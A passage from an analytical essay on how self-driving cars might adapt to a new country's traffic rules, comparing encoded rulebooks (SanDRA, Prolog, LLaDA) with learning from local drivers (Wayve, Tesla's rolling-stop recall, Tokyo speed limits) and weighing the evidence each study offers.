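A simpler explanation for Britain is that drivers had never heard of the rule. O'Toole and colleagues call the publicity limited, and an AA survey cited in *Drivers fail to follow updated Highway Code rules as millions remain unaware* (Visavadia, 2025) found that 61% of drivers had not read the new guidance months after it took effect. Although 45% of drivers picked the correct rule from four options and only 31% followed it, these two figures cannot rule out ignorance, because some drivers may have guessed correctly. If everyone who didn't know the rule guessed at random, only about 27% knew it.

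Better evidence comes from places with signs showing drivers what to do. Hydén, Svensson and Sakshaug (2007), in *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings*, studied 25 crossings in Swedish cities for six hours each. Even where signs and road markings required drivers to yield, 30% did not yield to cyclists. Fewer drivers yielded where cars were faster or more numerous, or where there were fewer bicycles. Hydén and colleagues suggest that some drivers rely on being heavier and better protected than cyclists. The results were preliminary, and some drivers may have missed the signs, but ignorance is unlikely to explain most of that 30%. The other 70% yielded, which suggests that London drivers would yield more often if something at the junction reminded them.

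Enforcement of Rule H2 is weak. Where the Highway Code uses "must", the rule is law, but Rule H2 says "should". Cycling UK's *Changes to the Highway Code* explains that breaking a "should" rule is not an offense in itself, although it can count against a driver in court. Regular fines would probably raise compliance. This explanation fits with the one from incentives, since a rule that works only when the police are watching is one that drivers have too little reason of their own to follow. In Sweden, the volunteers at the crossings had no police powers, and no fine could have added much to the fear of a head-on crash.

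British habits may also have needed more than three years to change. Transport Scotland also finds that drivers seldom apply the rule at side roads, and it suggests teaching the new priorities from a young age. That could work, but the Swedish yielding rule is a reason for doubt, because many of the drivers surveyed in 2005 had learned to drive long after 1967 and had no older rule to forget.

British researchers have had more success with painted stripes. Poulter and colleagues added zebra stripes to some of their photographs but left out the flashing beacons that make a British zebra crossing official, so the stripes put no extra legal duty on drivers. Even so, they raised the average yielding score from 3.87 to 5.43 for a left turn with a pedestrian waiting. On real streets, CIHT's *Westminster trial shows side road zebra crossings can transform pedestrian priority* (2026) reports that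 similar markings significantly improved compliance in central London. The stripes probably work partly by reminding drivers of the law, or misleading them about it, and partly by giving drivers and pedestrians a visible reason to expect the car to stop. Poulter and colleagues warn that drivers may then conclude that they have priority wherever there are no stripes.

### When a new text is enough

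These cases suggest that a new written rule changes behavior without much policing if each person is better off following it once others do, and if everyone has good reason to expect the others to start at the same time. Sweden's change of sides met both conditions, at great expense, while Britain's Rule H2 met neither. Even in Sweden, the conditions only ensured that people tried to follow the rule, and pedestrians kept looking the wrong way for weeks.

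These cases are about people changing their own behavior. A machine has no reflexes left over from an earlier rule unless it was trained to have them, and it would refuse to yield to save time only if its designers rewarded it for speed. Programmers might get a car to obey Rule H2 on every turn from the first day. But a machine given a new country's rules changes alone, unlike Swedish drivers, who all changed together, and the people around it may not follow those rules. A car that relied on Rule H2 to predict other drivers at the London junctions would have been wrong about roughly two-thirds of them.

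## Giving a self-driving car the local traffic code

Engineers have two main ways to give a car a new country's traffic code. They can translate each rule into a formula that software checks, or give a language model the legal text and ask it what the car should do. Either way, the rest of the car's software can stay as it is. There is commercial demand for cars that adapt this easily. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's page *Needs for Traffic Regulation Data in Automated Driving System Development*, developers will eventually need their products to work seamlessly across the whole country.

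### From a sentence of law to a formula

Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they can generally stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, write this rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true at different times:

G( precedes(x_obs, x) → keeps_safe_distance(x, x_obs) )

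Here x is the state of the self-driving car, including its position and speed, and x_obs is the state of another vehicle. The first term, precedes(x_obs, x), is true when the other vehicle is directly ahead of the car. The arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must be true too. G, short for "globally", means that the statement in brackets must hold at every moment the car is planning for. The formula therefore requires the car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle directly ahead of it.

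The formula still needs a definition of a safe distance. For Lin and colleagues, the gap must be larger than

d = v·t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b),

where v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, t is the car's reaction time, and a and b are the hardest braking that the car and the vehicle ahead can manage. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is its braking distance. The third is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while stopping, which the car can use as well.

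Suppose both vehicles are traveling at 30 meters per second (108 kilometers per hour), and that a is 6 and b is 8 meters per second squared. With the reaction time of 0.4 seconds that Lin and colleagues use, the safe distance is 12 + 75 − 56, or about 31 meters. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses a reaction time of one second in its version of the rule, which gives 49 meters. A German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in meters, gives 54. The shortest distance isn't necessarily wrong, because a machine may well react faster than a person. But the sentence in the regulations contains none of these numbers, so somebody has to choose them, and the right value for braking changes with the road surface.

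The formula also omits the word "generally". The regulations require this distance "generally", whereas G means always. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes an attempt to keep the word. Legal experts defined each term in the rule, and the word "generally" led to two formulas, one for cases in which a driver certainly obeys the rule and one for cases in which a driver certainly breaks it. For example, the software might report a violation only if neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the car is going faster than 10 meters per second. The software cannot decide cases that fit neither formula.

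### Exceptions, vague words and conflicts

Most rules are harder to translate than this one. Germany bans overtaking on the right, but Esterle and colleagues list exceptions for acceleration lanes, lanes that split off from the main road, deceleration lanes beside slow traffic, dense traffic, and town roads that aren't motorways. Their formula has to check the type of lane, the type of road and the density of traffic before it forbids overtaking on the right. They found no official density figure that a self-driving car could use, so they counted traffic as dense when at least eight other vehicles were within 20 meters. German law also requires drivers to overtake at a "substantially higher" speed. Courts had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 kilometers per hour, and Esterle and colleagues used that figure for cars.

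Drafters can fill gaps like these, but their work for one country doesn't carry over to the next. An engineer who moved the car to France would need to know how French courts interpret the French traffic code.

In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) built a clear example of a replaceable rulebook. They analyzed all 307 rules in the UK's Highway Code, dropped those that make no sense for a self-driving car, such as the advice on tinted glasses, and split up others. They ended up with 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The program takes the car's beliefs about the situation and its intended actions as input, and returns a list of actions marked "must" or "should". If a car leaves a foggy area with its fog lights on, the list includes turning them off. It also includes showing consideration for others, which Collenette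 and colleagues did not try to define.

They tried the program in a simple simulation with one car that obeyed every instruction and another that obeyed only the "musts". The second car turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The program didn't contain Rule H2, on giving way to waiting pedestrians, because Collenette and colleagues had used the Highway Code as it stood in September 2021, four months before the rule took effect. The second car would have ignored the rule anyway, because it says "should". Since the rules are kept separate, adding H2 would take only a line or two of code, but somebody has to notice that the Highway Code has changed. For the same reason, *GeoDrive-Bench* tells users to check its traffic handbooks against current official sources.

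A car that obeys the whole code can also look strange. Collenette and colleagues point out that the Highway Code lets drivers turn off their headlights at night on lit streets, which would worry other road users.

Rules can also conflict. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a car nearing a junction is following the vehicle ahead too closely. It can't restore the legal distance without braking hard, and another German rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. A human driver would probably consider the short gap a good reason. But under the formula, only an emergency maneuver counts as one, so the software finds no lawful plan and falls back on an emergency stop.

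In other cases the law's own rules conflict. Traffic on the main carriageway of a German motorway has priority over traffic joining it. Where a lane ends, however, drivers in the next lane must let the others in one at a time, like the teeth of a zipper. Esterle and colleagues found that the regulations don't specify which rule prevails.

Some engineers handle conflicts between rules by ranking them. Manas and colleagues describe a ranking that puts ethical principles above traffic law and cultural conventions below it, with zipper merging among the conventions. But zipper merging is the law in Germany, so it would have to move up the ranking when a car entered the country. Replacing the rules would therefore mean changing their priorities too. Manas and colleagues call encoding even one country's full traffic code and keeping it up to date daunting, and most researchers have encoded only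 a part, such as the rules for highways.

### Looking rules up in the driver's handbook

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA and three American universities, describes a system called LLaDA, short for Large Language Driving Assistant. LLaDA was an attempt to avoid translation altogether by working directly from the local driver's handbook.

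LLaDA starts with a plan in ordinary words, such as "turn right", along with a description of the scene and of anything unexpected. The language model GPT-4 reduces this to one or two keywords, and a text search finds the paragraphs of the handbook that contain them. GPT-4 then rewrites the plan using those paragraphs. The system needs no training, so moving it to another country only requires another handbook.

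In Li and colleagues' main example, a driver from California is about to turn right at a red light in New York City when someone honks. LLaDA finds the relevant passage and tells the driver not to turn, because the city bans right turns on red unless a sign allows them. In another, a Californian in the left lane of a German Autobahn keeps getting honked at from behind. LLaDA advises moving right because the left lane is for overtaking and faster vehicles.

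Both answers are correct, but in both cases other drivers' disapproval prompts the driver to look up the rule. LLaDA also gave the right answer about New York without being told about a honk when the plan already mentioned turning on red. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that LLaDA can't correct human drivers who don't realize they need to ask. A newcomer who breaks a local rule on an empty street gets no warning. A honk can also be ambiguous. In San Francisco, where turning right on red is usually legal, the driver behind may be honking because the car in front hasn't turned.

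LLaDA's advice about emergency vehicles in Germany is less reliable. When an emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a highway there, the advice is to move to the right and let it pass. Li and colleagues connect this advice with the *Rettungsgasse*, the corridor that German drivers form for emergency vehicles, but they also write that pulling over to the right is the American rule and is not standard in Germany.

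Section 11 of the German regulations requires drivers on a motorway to form the corridor as soon as traffic slows to walking pace or stops. Drivers in the leftmost lane move left and everyone else moves right, which opens a gap between the leftmost lane and the one next to it. In a traffic jam, LLaDA's advice would send a driver in the left lane into the ambulance's path. The advice would be correct for drivers in the other lanes, and usually sensible in flowing traffic, where drivers only have to clear the way. The plan LLaDA received didn't mention the lane or the speed of the traffic. Since the rule is in the regulations, this mistake is evidence against LLaDA's way of finding and applying rules, not against written rules in general.

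### From Singapore to Boston

Li and colleagues also tested LLaDA on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left, and Boston, where they drive on the right. They fine-tuned GPT-Driver, a planner built on a language model, on the Singapore recordings. They then had it plan three seconds of driving at a time in Boston, first by itself and then with guidelines from LLaDA.

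| | Planner alone | Planner with LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human driver's path | 0.63 m | 0.62 m |
| Distance after three seconds | 1.04 m | 1.02 m |
| Average collision rate | 0.58% | 0.56% |
| Collision rate at three seconds | 1.07% | 1.04% |

The average path improved by one centimeter, and the figures for the first second did not change. Li and colleagues give no margin of error, so the improvement could be due to chance.

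But the test was probably a poor measure of rule swapping. In most three-second stretches of driving, a lawful driver in Boston does the same thing as a lawful driver in Singapore, apart from being on the other side of the road. Even the side may have mattered little, because a car that starts in the correct lane can stay on the correct side by following that lane. If Boston's rules called for a different path in one stretch out of 100, and LLaDA improved the path by a meter each time, the average error would fall by only one centimeter. The result therefore fits both a system that hardly ever helps and one that helps a great deal on rare occasions.

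The scoring had other weaknesses. It rewarded the planner for copying the human driver, whether or not that driver obeyed the law. The other road users came from the recording, so they couldn't react to the car, and a plan that would have annoyed or confused them lost no points. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later test of how well AI models apply traffic rules, argues more generally that path errors and collision rates don't measure whether a system understands the rules.

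Li and colleagues also didn't report how well a planner trained in Boston would have done. Without that figure, nobody can tell how large the gap between foreign and local driving was, or how much of it LLaDA closed. Evaluating the moderate version of the claim requires this information. An error of 0.62 meters might already be about as good as the planner could get.

Li and colleagues also surveyed 24 people, three-quarters of them from the United States. Each participant saw eight cases with the relevant local law and LLaDA's advice. The paper reports that 70.3% thought the advice strictly followed the law and 82.8% found it very or extremely helpful. These must be percentages of the 192 answers to each question, or 135 and 159 answers, since 70.3% of 24 people is not a whole number. So at least 24 times, a participant found the advice very or extremely helpful without judging that it strictly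 followed the law. Participants were comparing the advice with the law printed next to it, and most had probably never driven under that law. Their answers are therefore some evidence that the advice was clear, but weak evidence that it would work on the road.

In a separate safety check, LLaDA made no dangerous suggestions in 50 examples each involving stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and pedestrians crossing. The result is reassuring about safety, but it is weak evidence that LLaDA can adapt to local rules, because the safe response to a red light or a pedestrian in the road is much the same everywhere.

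### Systems since LLaDA

LLaDA is now mainly of historical interest. It relied on GPT-4, ran too slowly to control a car, and could miss a rule if the keywords were wrong. In April 2026, Jian, Yu and colleagues released a more careful system in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*. They point out that a search for work-zone rules may return general speed limits instead, so their system describes both laws and traffic scenes with the same 227 labels, such as "T-intersection".

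The researchers divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labeled each one with the conditions under which it applies. For each label, they trained a short prompt that helps a small language model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether the label applies to a provision. On the road, the system labels the scene and retrieves a provision only if the scene has every label that the provision requires. The language model then turns the retrieved provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do.

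Jian and colleagues measured the labeling with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. Their system scored 0.804, and the best alternative 0.513. Without help, the same language model found 96% of the right labels, but only 19% of the labels it chose were right. For example, it tended to label any law that mentioned traffic lights as being about intersections.

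They then tested the final lists on 896 combinations of conditions, drawn from 5,897 Chinese traffic scenes. The lists scored 0.733 for required actions, against 0.364 for the best alternative, and 0.772 for forbidden actions, against 0.390. These scores measure how many words the lists share with human-written ones. A wrong instruction can share most of its words with the right one, so 0.772 does not mean that 77% of the prohibitions were correct.

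The team also used the system to monitor 20 self-driving entries at a national competition in China, in 15 situations designed to provoke violations. Of these entries, 85% crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to yield to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. Experts confirmed the findings. The entries came from leading research institutions, so explicit traffic rules might be useful even for a car that never leaves its own country.

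Jian and colleagues have added legal requirements to maps of more than 1,500 kilometers of road in nine robotaxi regions in China and the United States, but they measured accuracy only on Chinese law. Their results are good evidence that software can find and apply one country's written rules much better than before. They don't show how well the system works after switching to another country's rules, or how much of the labeling people would have to repeat for American law.

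Ma and colleagues more directly compare giving a model rules with training it on them. Their test has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on traffic rules from five countries. GPT-5 pro, a leading model of 2025, correctly answered 86.9% of questions about single rules but only 44.2% of those where rules conflicted. Human drivers scored over 98%. Newer models would probably do better.

The researchers then gave five smaller models help in stages. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their average scores by 1 to 3 percentage points. Supplying relevant rules added another 3 to 5 points, and fine-tuning on example questions added 18 to 24 more. This suggests the models needed practice in applying rules more than the text itself. However, the training and test questions came from the same source, so the models may partly have learned what kind of answer scores well. Larger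 models might also make better use of the supplied rules.

Lin and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4o. Adding three German traffic rules to its prompt made it only slightly easier to find a safe action in recorded city traffic. Checking its choices against formulas had a much larger effect. In simulated driving on a crowded four-lane highway, where GPT-4o already had the rules in its prompt, the car kept the legal distance for 27.2 of 30 steps with the check, up from 17.5 without it. But with the check, the car also spent a quarter of its time in emergency maneuvers, up from 7%, and covered 68 meters instead of 94. This was partly because the simulation often started with vehicles too close together.

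When Esterle and colleagues applied their formulas to recordings of German traffic, they found that drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time, and that roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. A car that strictly keeps the written distance will therefore keep braking for gaps that other drivers consider normal.

Formulas that check a car's choices while it drives are at least easy to replace. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a design that instead includes traffic rules in the reward a driving model receives during training. Engineers would probably have to retrain such a model to change its rules.

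### Rules that are easy to swap

Swapping the written rules works well when a car can easily tell whether a rule applies and the rule requires a definite action. Speed limits are the clearest case because the limit is a number the car can read from a sign or a map. Every run in Lin and colleagues' highway simulation obeyed the limit, with or without the formal check. Turns on red are nearly as simple, since one sentence can state the difference between New York's rule and San Francisco's.

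Switching the side of the road is a larger change, because it also affects which lane is for overtaking and which turns cross oncoming traffic. But most of this follows from knowing which side the country drives on. A planner trained only on left-hand traffic may still tend to drive as if traffic kept left, just as the Swedish pedestrians had old habits to overcome.

These successes matter because a mistake about such rules, like driving on the wrong side of the road, can kill someone, whereas creeping too timidly at a four-way stop holds up traffic. A system could also learn which side of the road to use from recordings of local drivers. Those recordings might show how long a driver will wait behind a car at a red light before honking, which the rule allowing right turns on red in San Francisco doesn't cover.

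## Learning to drive from local drivers, including their unlawful habits

Engineers can train a car on recordings of people driving instead of giving it new rules. In the simplest method, imitation learning, each training example pairs what a car's sensors recorded at one moment with what the human driver did next. A neural network outputs a path, and training adjusts the network to bring that path closer to the driver's. After enough examples, a single network can turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. Engineers call this end-to-end learning because no separate stage applies written rules.

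Learning from recordings of local drivers could capture conventions that nobody can fully state, without an engineer having to notice them first. If drivers in Boston creep forward at four-way stops, the recordings show how far they creep and when they give up, even if the drivers couldn't explain how they judge it. But the recordings also include illegal turns and speeding, and nothing in them marks these as mistakes.

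Only a few researchers were working on end-to-end driving a decade ago, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), but many developers now use at least some of it. Tesla switched to it a few years ago, and Waymo combines it with maps and hand-written software. Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, sells it to carmakers as a way of driving anywhere. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, believes Wayve can enter new markets quickly because it doesn't need to map the roads or write code for local quirks.

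### From Britain to the United States

Wayve expanded to the United States in October 2024 with a model that had never been trained on right-hand traffic, and first tested it there without training it on any American data. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that performance lagged at first and improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data. Another 400 hours brought a "40X" improvement and raised performance to the British level. Wayve collected all 500 hours in eight weeks. The company's own press release, reprinted as Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, describes the model only as "approaching" British levels.

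These are the company's figures, and neither article defines performance. It might mean the distance a car covers before its human supervisor has to step in. A fortyfold improvement could then mean going from one intervention every mile to one every 40 miles, or from one every 100 miles to one every 4,000. It is also unclear whether the factor of 40 counts from the first day or from the 100-hour mark. If it counts from the 100-hour mark, the total improvement would be 200-fold. The comparison with Britain is more informative, but only to someone who knows how well the car drove there.

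The figures also don't separate learning the law from learning local customs. *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) lists American signs, traffic laws and driving behaviors together as things the model adapted to. Wayve tested four-way stops and right turns on red separately, and the model's pass rates rose as the American training data grew from 10 to 500 hours. But a four-way stop involves both a written rule about who goes first and the custom of creeping forward, so the model could pass by learning either.

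A test could show whether a network had learned the law or the local custom by using a situation where they disagree. For example, the law requires a complete stop at a stop sign even when the junction is empty, but many drivers roll through. A network that had learned the custom would roll through too. The test would also show whether the company had removed those drivers from the training data.

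Wayve's first results in Germany were three times as good as its first results in the United States, even though the model had no German training data. The company credits the variety of its training data. That may be right, but much of the difference could simply come from the side of the road. The model's first American test was also its first time driving on the right. By the time it was tested in Germany, where traffic also keeps to the right, it had learned from American traffic.

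Wayve's Japanese figures raise a similar problem. EVMagz, a trade news site, reports that performance in Japan doubled within a month, with local recordings making up only 1% of the data. After further work, it rose by up to 275% (3.75-fold) in Japan and up to 150% (2.5-fold) in Britain, where the model had nothing new to learn about local traffic. If these figures are comparable, general improvements to the model could account for most of the Japanese gain, leaving only a factor of 1.5 to be explained by learning about Japan.

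### Ninety cities without retraining

Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a 2025 tour in which one model drove in 90 cities across Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, without retraining, detailed maps or code for particular regions. It drove for more than 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas, always with a human supervisor. Wayve didn't report how often the supervisors intervened, so the tour shows that the model could drive in all these places with help, but not how much help it needed.

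The cities were also less foreign to the model than the tour's title suggests. Wayve's test cars had already driven in 38% of them. In another 47%, the company had a small amount of data from carmakers or other outside fleets. Only 14%, or about 13 cities, were completely new, and even those may have been in countries that the model's training data covered well. Wayve has its own fleets collecting data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and one of the places it highlights from the tour is Yokohama, which is next to Tokyo and probably has similar driving customs.

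By February 2026 Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities, according to its announcement on the website of OTPP, a Canadian pension fund that invests in the company. The Robot Report, a trade publication, treats the figure as Wayve's claim. Wayve calls the driving zero-shot because it did not fine-tune the model for particular cities beforehand. But the training data came from more than 70 countries, so it probably included most of the driving cultures in those cities.

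In September 2026 Wayve began carrying Uber passengers anywhere in London except to and from its airports (Wayve, 2026). The service started with 15 cars. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) reports that each must carry a supervisor because regulators don't yet allow fully driverless cars. Kendall told CBS that London has over ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco. Passengers are harder to satisfy than test engineers, but London is Wayve's home city, so the service doesn't test whether its cars can adapt to a new one.

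These results have gaps, but they are evidence against the weak version of the claim, that new written rules are necessary. The car apparently learned to turn right on red even though nobody seems to have given it an American traffic code. The rules still reached it indirectly, through recordings of drivers who had learned them, mostly from a handbook and an instructor.

A network trained only on recordings of local drivers would have failed in Sweden on the morning the country switched to driving on the right. Every Swedish recording up to Saturday night would have trained it to keep left, which was dangerous by Sunday morning. A car with a replaceable rulebook could have switched at 5:00 with everyone else, but the network would have needed recordings from another country or some way for engineers to give it the new rule.

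### Using observations to choose a convention

Wayve's approach takes a lot of recorded driving. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2019), Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, then researchers at Facebook, showed how a program could learn a group's convention from much less data. In self-play, a program learns by playing a simulated game against copies of itself and doing more of whatever earns a reward. In a traffic game, it soon learns to avoid collisions, but it can do so by keeping either left or right, because its copies always keep to the same side. It therefore does very well in training but crashes when it joins people who keep to the other side.

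Lerer and Peysakhovich added to self-play a few observations of the group the program would join. During training, the program is rewarded both for doing well against copies of itself and for acting as the observed people did. A small example shows why this works. Suppose the program keeps right with probability p, and two drivers who meet score 1 each if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 otherwise. Against a copy of itself, keeping right scores p on average and keeping left scores 1 − p, so self-play pushes p up if it starts above one half and down if it starts below.

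Now suppose that the local drivers all keep right, and give the program a bonus of λ times the logarithm of p for matching them. The number λ sets how much the observations count. The total push on p is then

(2p − 1) + λ/p,

where the first part comes from self-play and the second from the observations. The program moves toward the right whenever this sum is positive. If λ is 0.05, a program that starts at p = 0.45 ends up keeping right, although self-play alone would have taken it to the left. One that starts at 0.4 still goes left. If λ is larger than 1/8, the sum is positive for every value of p, so the program ends up on the right wherever it starts.

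Self-play teaches the program to drive, so the observations only have to guide it toward one of the arrangements that would work. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in three simulated settings involving traffic, communication and teamwork. In each, a small amount of observed behavior greatly increased the chance that the program would fit in with its new partners. The method worked even in a setting where self-play alone very rarely found the partners' convention.

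An engineer using this method could adapt a car to a new city by changing the observations it learns from instead of its rules. At a Pittsburgh traffic light, for example, there is one equilibrium where the left-turning driver goes first and another where oncoming traffic does, so recordings from a few junctions might be enough for a program to learn the local one. The simulation has to be realistic enough to include the convention, though. If simulated cars can't flash their headlights, the program will never learn what a flash means. The method also adopts whatever local drivers do, so it would learn the unlawful Pittsburgh left as readily as a lawful custom.

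### Copying the cars nearby

Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, did not use stored recordings. Their simulated car watches the human drivers around it and copies them if they are all doing the same thing. It can therefore move over for an ambulance when the other drivers do, even if it does not know that it should.

The car measures agreement by variance, which is small when the other drivers behave alike. At each moment it looks for the plan with the highest value of

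R − β × (sum of d/σ²).

Here R is the car's usual reward, for goals such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. For each feature of the other cars' movement, such as direction or distance covered, d is how far the car's plan departs from the other drivers' average, and σ² is the variance among those drivers. The sum covers three groups of cars: those that have passed through the car's present position, those in its lane and those nearby on the road. The weight β sets how much fitting in matters relative to R.

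Suppose the speed limit is 65 miles per hour and four nearby cars are doing 74, 75, 75 and 76. Their average is 75 and their variance is about 0.67. If d is the difference in speed, the penalty for a car that plans to do 65 is 10/0.67, or 15. If the four cars are doing 60, 70, 80 and 90 instead, the average is still 75, but the variance is about 167 and the penalty is only 0.06. The penalty strongly favors speeding up in the first case and barely favors it in the second.

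Landolfi and Dragan simulated four situations. In one, a stalled car blocked the lane, and the self-driving car's sensors missed it. A car with the usual reward crashed, while the car that copied other drivers swerved where they had. In another, the copying car moved to the right lane with everyone else as an ambulance approached. In the third, the surrounding traffic was slightly over the speed limit, and the copying car sped up too, though not quite to their speed, because its usual reward still favored the limit. In the last, three cars ahead left the highway, and the copying car followed them off the exit although its own route went straight on.

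The wrong exit shows the method's main limit. Low variance means that drivers are behaving alike, but it doesn't distinguish between drivers who share a reason, such as an obstacle, and drivers who just happen to be going the same way. Landolfi and Dragan also tested whether the car copied too much. When the other drivers all behaved erratically, it drove almost exactly as it would have alone, and when they shared a speed but went in different directions, it copied only the speed.

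Grouping cars by lane could help with the corridor that German drivers form for ambulances, a case LLaDA got wrong. Drivers in different lanes may move in opposite directions, but those in the same lane move the same way. A car that compared itself with others in its lane should therefore move the correct way without being given the rule. Landolfi and Dragan did not test this, and the third group, which includes all nearby cars, might make the method less reliable in a heavy jam.

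A car can use this method only when there are other drivers to copy. The first driver at a Pittsburgh light has nobody ahead to follow, and the oncoming driver is meant to do something different. A car arriving at an empty junction has nobody to copy either. Landolfi and Dragan don't consider the method a permanent solution, since they hope self-driving cars will eventually replace many of the human drivers it depends on.

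The researchers also surveyed people, who preferred the copying car to the ordinary one despite mistakes like taking the wrong exit. That is unsurprising when copying can prevent a crash, but participants still preferred it when the researchers left out the stalled car and the advantages were mostly social. These opinions about a hypothetical car are weak evidence of how passengers would react to missing their turn.

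### Copying the violations

Landolfi and Dragan count speeding up with the traffic as a success, although it breaks the law. The main objection to learning from local drivers is that a system that copies them also copies their violations, and it cannot distinguish harmless local habits from dangerous ones.

Under Britain's Rule H2, drivers who are turning at a junction should give way to people waiting to cross. Most of the drivers O'Toole and colleagues watched in London did not, so a network trained on them would learn that cars usually turn without stopping for someone waiting at the curb. Training it on more recordings of such drivers would reinforce that pattern.

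Developers can try to choose better drivers to copy. Walter Isaacson reports in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk told the people at Tesla who graded clips of human driving for training to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. This probably removes a good deal of reckless driving from the training data. But somebody has to decide what good driving is, so choosing the data still requires a standard. Selection is also hardest for the violations that nearly everyone commits, because there are few lawful examples to choose from.

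### Tesla's rolling stops

Many American drivers roll slowly through stop signs when nobody is around, although this is unlawful. From October 2020, test versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software could do the same. In January 2022, after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla agreed to recall all 53,822 cars that had the software (Tesla's safety recall report to NHTSA, number 22V-037).

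According to the report, a car could roll through a junction only if every approach had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The car had to be already moving at less than 5.6 miles per hour, and visibility had to be good enough. It also must have detected no pedestrians or cyclists and no relevant moving cars near the junction. The report stated that entering such a junction without stopping could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, and removed it with a software update. Musk replied on Twitter that there had been no safety issue, because the car slowed to about 2 miles per hour and went on only if the way was clear.

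The list of conditions suggests that Tesla's engineers had carefully specified when the car could roll through a stop sign, although people sometimes cite the recall as a warning about imitation. The engineers had written down a local custom, but it was still illegal. The regulator objected for that reason and because of the possible risk, without waiting for a crash. So even a complete description of an unwritten custom doesn't settle whether a car may follow it.

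Tesla could switch off the rolling stop because it was a distinct function. An end-to-end network that learned the habit from recordings would have no such switch. Engineers would have to retrain it on drivers who stop, or add a separate check that overrules it. They might also have trouble detecting the habit. Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in Japan, and its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters, in the story Claims Journal carried, that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions."

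Waymo keeps its hand-written software partly for this reason and argues that end-to-end models can't guarantee safety at scale. Wayve's engineers reply that written safety rules break down in unusual situations, which nobody thought to write rules for. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies the safety of autonomous systems at the University of Warwick, would not call either technology safer. Combining the two seems sensible for everyday traffic law. A network can learn from recordings how other drivers behave, including how often they roll through stop signs, while a written rule ensures that the car itself stops.

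### The speed limit in Tokyo

Obeying a stop sign delays a car by a few seconds, but obeying a speed limit that everyone else ignores may cause more trouble. In October 2026 Toyota and Waymo announced that they would start testing robotaxis in Japan the next year. In his column *トヨタ×ウェイモの無人タクシーには思わぬ壁がある* ("Toyota and Waymo's driverless taxis face an unexpected obstacle"), the motoring critic Mitsuhiro Kunisawa (2026) argues that the obstacle is Japan's traffic law. He writes that practically no car keeps to the limit on Tokyo's expressways, and that even the official cars carrying Supreme Court judges speed as soon as they enter.

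A driver who keeps to the limit on an expressway gets tailgated and disrupts traffic, according to Kunisawa. He has ridden in many self-driving test cars and thinks that fully lawful driving works only in places with very little traffic, such as Hachijojima, an island of about 7,000 people. On other roads, a car that waits for every pedestrian at a busy crossing may never get across, and one that obeys the rules about bicycles may be unable to overtake them.

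Kunisawa's column is a polemic and gives no measurements, and a car at the speed limit might manage well enough in the slower lane. But the danger from a car's speed depends partly on how fast the others are going, since cars moving at different speeds keep catching up with each other. Driving at the customary speed is therefore partly a convention, like keeping to one side of the road, and a car that departs from it alone may create a hazard. The convention is also dangerous, because crashes at higher speeds are worse, so the road would be safer if everyone slowed down together.

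Swapping the written rules works badly here, even though speed limits are clear and easy to encode. An American robotaxi given the Japanese limits would drive lawfully but, if Kunisawa is right, would be unwelcome unless it broke them as local drivers do. Kunisawa wants the authorities to change the roads and the rules so that a car can obey the law, starting with speed limits that don't match how people drive. This would bring the written rules closer to local convention, so engineers wouldn't have to choose between them. But a single company can't make these changes, and the police might have good reasons for keeping a limit that drivers dislike.

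### What experts would have the car do

Specialists disagree about such cases as well. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. One, a Dutch social scientist, wanted cars to adapt to local customs about who yields. Another, an American safety consultant, objected to copying unsafe habits and argued that a car should obey the rules at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore them.

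Yet the same consultant thought that a car should match the speed of the traffic rather than the posted limit when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. These views are consistent if the test is safety, because ignoring the rules at a roundabout adds risk, while matching the speed of the traffic may reduce it. By that test, the engineer can't rely on the law or local custom alone and has to estimate the danger of each option in each place.

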